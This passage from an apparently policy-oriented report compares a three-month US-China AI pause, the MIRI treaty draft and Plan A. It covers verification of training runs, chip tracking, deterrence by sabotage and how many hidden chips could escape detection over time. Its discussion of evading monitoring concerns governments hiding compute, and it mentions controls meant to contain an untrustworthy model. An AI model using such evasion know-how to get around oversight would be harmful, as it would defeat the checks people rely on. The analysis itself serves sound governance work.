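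In reality the threat would be expensive to carry out. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. Throttling could be narrower, but China could retaliate. Inside Retail's *Inside China's expanding economic toolkit targeting the US* reports that since October 2025 China has passed laws to punish foreign entities that move supply chains elsewhere and tightened licensing for rare earths, which many high-tech products need. Rhodium Group expects concern about retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls. If Beijing expects the same, it may not believe a broader threat.

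Thorbecke objects to the whole approach and wants AI safety talks kept separate from the economic contest. Once AI limits are part of a trade negotiation, either government can offer to relax them in exchange for something else. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that pressure would bring a quick deal, since it finds that Beijing cares more about its long-term competitive position than about breakthroughs with Trump.

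An American trade threat also does nothing to deter an American breakout, which is more likely than a Chinese one in the first months. China would need a penalty of its own, and could use its control of rare earths. A workable deal might specify what each side could restrict after a proven violation and when it would have to lift the restrictions. Such a deal would put less pressure on China to join than the threat Salib and Goldstein want, but Beijing would find it easier to accept.

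### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists think governments could prevent a dangerous AI project by threatening to disable it, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so threats of sabotage will probably arise anyway, and governments should make them as stable as possible.

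Such a standoff is attractive because neither side has to sign anything, but each still has to know what the other is doing to tell when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that it would be stable only if both sides had sufficient visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there has to be a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop before it is too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that rivals could observe enough. The framework itself includes verification and mutual observation, so even its supporters don't propose to do without monitoring.

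Gan's payoffs suggest that the threat of sabotage would reduce the need for monitoring only a little. If sabotage lowered the value of a failed breakout from 1.0 to zero, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 percent to 22 percent.

Mistakes would also become more dangerous. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real monitors will produce false alarms. Restarting a research program because of a false alarm would damage an agreement, but attacking another country's data center could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, including that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons should make leaders more cautious, but they also make a miscalculation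 much worse.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that someone in a chain of command may not learn that a threat has changed. It finds that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and doesn't settle which risk is greater. Governments may end up with some form of this standoff if talks fail. The standoff is a poor reason to skip an agreement, because each side would still need most of the monitoring and would have to do it without the other's consent.

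### What an exit clause should contain

Either side may want to leave the agreement because it has caught the other cheating, because it thinks the deal has become unfair, or because the agreed term has ended. The exit clause should treat these cases differently.

The agreement should start with a fixed end date. Gan's figures support the earlier conclusion that a follower could not catch up during a three-month deal even if it cheated from the first day. A follower with as much compute as the leader would still need more than a month to catch up when the leader restarted. A three-month extension would remove that protection, so the two governments should renew the deal only after a new count of chips and a new estimate of the catch-up time. If either refuses, the limits should end on the original date without an accusation of bad faith.

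The deadline for detecting a violation should get shorter with each renewal. If the leader needs a month to restart, Gan's catch-up times give a deadline of 11 months at the start of the pause, 7.6 months after one year and 4.7 months after two. These are upper limits for a follower that is well behind. A faster kind of breakout would have to be detected within days. A limit on new chips would make the deadline shorten more slowly, and in Gan's model a complete freeze on compute would stop it from shortening.

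After a suspected violation, the two sides should follow a fast challenge procedure like Daley's. If the suspected side refuses inspectors, or if the evidence holds up, the other side should be free to restart at once. The clause should name who makes that decision, because a month of argument delays a restart as much as a month of engineering work. It should also include the agreed trade penalties.

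A side that leaves for any other reason should give notice and keep the monitors running until the notice period ends. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but the whole interim deal would last only that long, so two weeks would be more realistic. During that time neither side could start a forbidden run, and inspectors could check that neither was loading one onto its chips.

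The clause must also address each government's fear of coming second. The two governments could promise to lift the limits on the same day and to publish their chip counts beforehand, so that neither gains a head start. They could also commit to the same safety research during the pause. Gan estimates that a verified commitment of this kind would extend the limit in the main example from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. It would also leave both countries better prepared if they started racing again.

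## Two long-term regimes: the MIRI treaty draft and Plan A

A three-month deal is meant to give governments time to set up a lasting agreement, and two groups have described in detail what one might look like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treaty draft would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI development continue under joint supervision but slow it by about ten years. Both plans require much tighter control over chips and research than an interim deal.

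### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They doubt that companies will learn to make superintelligence reliably pursue intended goals before building it. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies a halt.

The central rules limit the size of training runs. Companies could freely do runs below 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ceiling of 10²³ for post-training. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so no company could legally train it again. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous, and because by the time an agreement starts, better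 algorithms will let a run of any given size produce a more capable model.

For a monitored run, a company would send its code, data and estimated number of operations to a new technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The technical body could examine the model at certain points during training and pause the run if it found something alarming.

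Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions used earlier, they would take 18 days to complete 10²² operations and almost five years to complete 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the main ban quickly. One online reader thought the limit was too strict, because 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest runs of 2025. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory. A data center would have to close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

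The draft also restricts research on more capable general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites, and on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the AI research they want to stop, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would check that permitted training uses only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Defining what is forbidden is the hard part, and a member of the MIRI team acknowledged in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the details.

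An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, including approving short-notice inspections. A member under suspicion could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, unless the detailed rules prevent it. The draft also commits both countries to checking each other with their own intelligence services, which is important because of this possible veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

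A state would have five days to answer an accusation. According to MIRI, penalties for a violation could include extra monitoring, the loss of AI hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, other states could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes against facilities developing superintelligence.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of demonstrated success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to help the others make sure it left without the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A state racing to build superintelligence would be unlikely to wait that long.

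### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story about the years up to 2040. The project recommends the policies in the story but does not predict that governments will adopt them. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project puts its arrival in 2030 if the two governments do not act decisively.

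The plan would slow AI development rather than halt it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with project lead Daniel Kokotajlo, note that the economy would still roughly double every year. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each can take time on safety without worrying that the other will cut corners.

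Under Plan A, both governments would have to know where nearly all AI chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project thinks investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies would run the chips in licensed data centers called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could enter. The project expects the necessary verification technology to take one to two years.

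The monitored chips could do only inference until inspectors could verify permitted training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the available effort into inference-only verification. Checking that a training run follows the rules is harder, but without it Plan A would in effect be a halt. In the story, companies resume making their models more capable in January 2030. If that requires technology that takes one to two years to develop, engineers would have to start work between January 2028 and January 2029.

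Plan A would make all AI research public, so dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. It would also slow algorithmic progress so that most improvement came from larger training runs, which are easier to control than ideas. Publishing the research would remove one of the main objections to inspections, since a rival's auditors would find few secret methods to steal. But it would also end the American lead, and a hidden project could use the published methods.

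The deal would also give each side the ability to destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapsed. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

The researcher Tom Davidson compares Plan A's growing stock of chips to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to capabilities research if the rules broke down. Among its ideas for further work, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) suggests a version that would limit compute instead of algorithms, which Larsen thinks would be easier to enforce. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8.

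Other critics called chip tracking a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replied that people in the technology industry tend to mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. Friedman's stronger objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can show whether a state is keeping its promises but cannot give it a reason to keep them as technology, leaders and relative power change. Even with good verification, each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes.

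### Does a long halt need an exit plan?

Supporters of the two designs agree about much of the first few years. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups both as plans for a global pause that would, with luck, last decades. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either design. Supporters disagree mostly about how to use the time a pause provides.

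In an online discussion of the two designs, a supporter of Plan A objected that the MIRI draft lacks a good exit plan because its research ban would also slow safety research. More capable models make better research assistants and experimental subjects. This supporter would let developers keep improving models as long as they could show that their controls would contain even an untrustworthy model.

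A defender of the MIRI draft replied that its governing body could decide when to resume, once people brought it credible evidence of safety. The defender saw no point in fixing the details now, because decision-makers would know more later. Another expected that safety researchers would ask the same body for more compute if they needed it.

The objection is only partly right, because the draft does have conditions for ending the halt. But it says little about how researchers would meet them while so much AI research was illegal. Plan A offers researchers a clearer route, but it requires someone to judge correctly, repeatedly, that the next model will still be controllable. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

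The two sides also want different amounts of assurance. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. The Plan A supporter agreed that the world might need decades, but did not agree that it certainly would, and reported that regimes like these often broke down in wargames. If a regime had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of surviving for 10 years but only a 28 percent chance of surviving for 25. Waiting for more assurance is therefore worthwhile only if safety research advances fast enough to make up for the growing risk of collapse.

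Governments could sign an interim deal without settling this dispute, but they would have to settle it before choosing a successor. The answer determines whether they build tools to prevent any training on chips or tools to supervise it.

### How the long-term regimes differ from an interim deal

| | Three-month interim deal | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop just before unconstrained recursive self-improvement and prepare a lasting deal | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Slow development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
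| Time to start | Weeks | Several stages of negotiation and testing | One to two years for verification technology |
| Duration | Three months, perhaps with extensions | As long as necessary, possibly decades | About a decade |
| Parties | United States, China and their leading companies | United States and China, then nearly all other states | United States and China, then companies and governments worldwide |
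| Legal form | Voluntary company charter and a short agreement between governments | Treaty-like agreement with 15 articles | International deal and domestic regulation |
| What is monitored | The largest data centers, and signs of large hidden ones | Clusters above 16 H100s, chip factories, runs above 10²² operations, and researchers | Nearly all AI chips, licensed data centers and AI research |
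| Intrusiveness | High at a few sites, for a short time | High across the industry, for years | High, with foreign auditors and public research |
| Tolerable error | Hidden clusters of up to about 32,000 chips | No hidden data center that could train superintelligence | Perhaps 1.5 percent of existing chips untraced |
| Research | Safety research continues | Work toward superintelligence is illegal | Continues in public, with slower algorithmic progress |
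| New chips | Counted where possible | Tracked from the factory to monitored sites | Tracked, and used for larger permitted runs |
| Enforcement | The other side restarts, with agreed trade penalties | Sanctions, then cyber or military action | Each side can destroy the other's compute |
| Ending | Fixed date | Safety conditions met, or 12 months' notice | Gradual development up to superintelligence |

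Other countries matter much more in a long agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. The two governments therefore need nearly every country to accept the limits of a ten-year agreement, whereas for a three-month one they need other countries mainly to report on chips their companies rent abroad.

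A long agreement also has to be less disruptive than a short one. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause on training adopted today would probably require shutting data centers down until better verification tools allowed them to reopen. Companies might survive a few months of partial closure, but few governments would keep their data centers idle for years. The MIRI draft therefore gives inspectors continuous physical access at first, with the aim of replacing some of their visits with tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips.

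The threat to restart development backs an interim deal, but it would not be very believable from governments that had accepted a decades-long halt because they feared a race. The MIRI draft instead relies on sanctions and military strikes, despite the danger of acting on a false alarm.

### Why small leaks matter more as years pass

Suppose an agreement is meant to prevent any hidden training run that would match a run of 10²⁶ operations using today's methods. The table shows how many hidden H100s could complete such a run before the agreement ended, at the speed assumed earlier. The last column assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year. It also assumes that, in an agreement lasting several years, a cheater waits until the final year and uses the methods available at the start of that year.

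| Length of agreement | Hidden chips needed if methods stay the same | Hidden chips needed if methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 3 years | 2,600 | 880 |
| 5 years | 1,600 | 100 |
| 10 years | 790 | Fewer than 1 |

Satellites have a good chance of finding 32,000 chips at one site but almost no chance of finding 880, which could share a building with ordinary offices. By the seventh year, at the same rate of progress, 16 chips would be enough, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep that many without monitoring. The last figure is only an extrapolation, since a single chip could not hold a leading model in its memory and the trend may not last ten years. Still, the trend is why the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithmic progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous,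 and they would not want governments to monitor those.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A similar discovery could make a safe number of hidden chips dangerous with almost no warning. Such a discovery is unlikely to happen and spread to a secret project in time to matter during a three-month deal.

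Plan A lets methods improve, so the number of hidden chips it can tolerate should shrink faster than under the MIRI draft. But a hidden project would have to overtake monitored companies that are also advancing, rather than pass a fixed limit. Larsen estimates that a hidden project with a tenth of those companies' research compute would progress about six times more slowly than they do.

The two groups therefore count leaks differently. If investigators failed to trace 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's tally, they would miss about 300,000. Those chips become a smaller share of the total as factories make more, and at the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's estimates, only 0.1 percent of the world's compute would go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. They are right if AI becomes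 dangerous at a certain level of capability, but the share matters more if a hidden project is dangerous mainly when it gets ahead of everyone else.

### Moving from one to the other

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft all at once, and describes a path with several stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking chips and research at home, and they begin developing verification methods.
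2. They open secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most important AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test together how to verify them.
4. They turn the limits into a binding agreement, and other countries join.

The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although the two governments have not finished the first. An interim deal would impose limits right away, with rough verification, and postpone much of the work from the earlier stages. This makes sense in a crisis, but the governments would still have to do that work, because neither long-term regime could begin without, for example, a register of chips.

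A three-month interim deal is probably too short to prepare a long-term regime, since Plan A's verification technology would take at least a year. Dean and Larsen estimate that if companies limited capabilities work to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027, they would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They want governments to use that year to put Plan A or a halt like MIRI's in place. An interim deal would need three extensions to last that long, and by then it could tolerate only about 7,900 hidden chips, down from 32,000.

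Extensions create a risk that the temporary deal becomes permanent without becoming stronger. Renewing a short agreement is much easier than negotiating a treaty, and leaders who have told the public that the danger is under control may not want to reopen the subject. This may have happened with nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, which ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and states did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996. The partial treaty was still worthwhile, and disputes over verification and the arms race might have delayed the full ban anyway. But an AI agreement gets weaker every year if its inspectors and rules stay the same, whereas underground tests were no more dangerous in 1970 than in 1963.

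The country that is ahead would have less reason to replace a freeze that preserves its lead. Salib expects Beijing to reject permanent second place, so it might refuse even a three-month freeze if it thought Washington would keep renewing it. Some supporters of a long pause would increase that suspicion. Alexander describes one aim of such a pause as taking steps to "fortify" it so it can last indefinitely. Negotiators who want a lasting halt should therefore seek separate consent for it rather than make the interim deal hard to leave.

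A weak deal could also make a better one harder to reach. Scher and colleagues argue that delay lets chips spread and gives governments time to build large secret data centers, which they think probably did not exist in 2025. An interim deal that limited training but ignored chips would allow both to continue. The two governments should therefore register new chips and ban undeclared large sites from the first day, even if neither is needed to verify the first three months. They could then make each extension depend on a specific improvement, such as a finished count of chips at the first renewal and working network taps at the second. If they missed a target, they would have to choose openly between extending a deal with known gaps and letting the limits expire.
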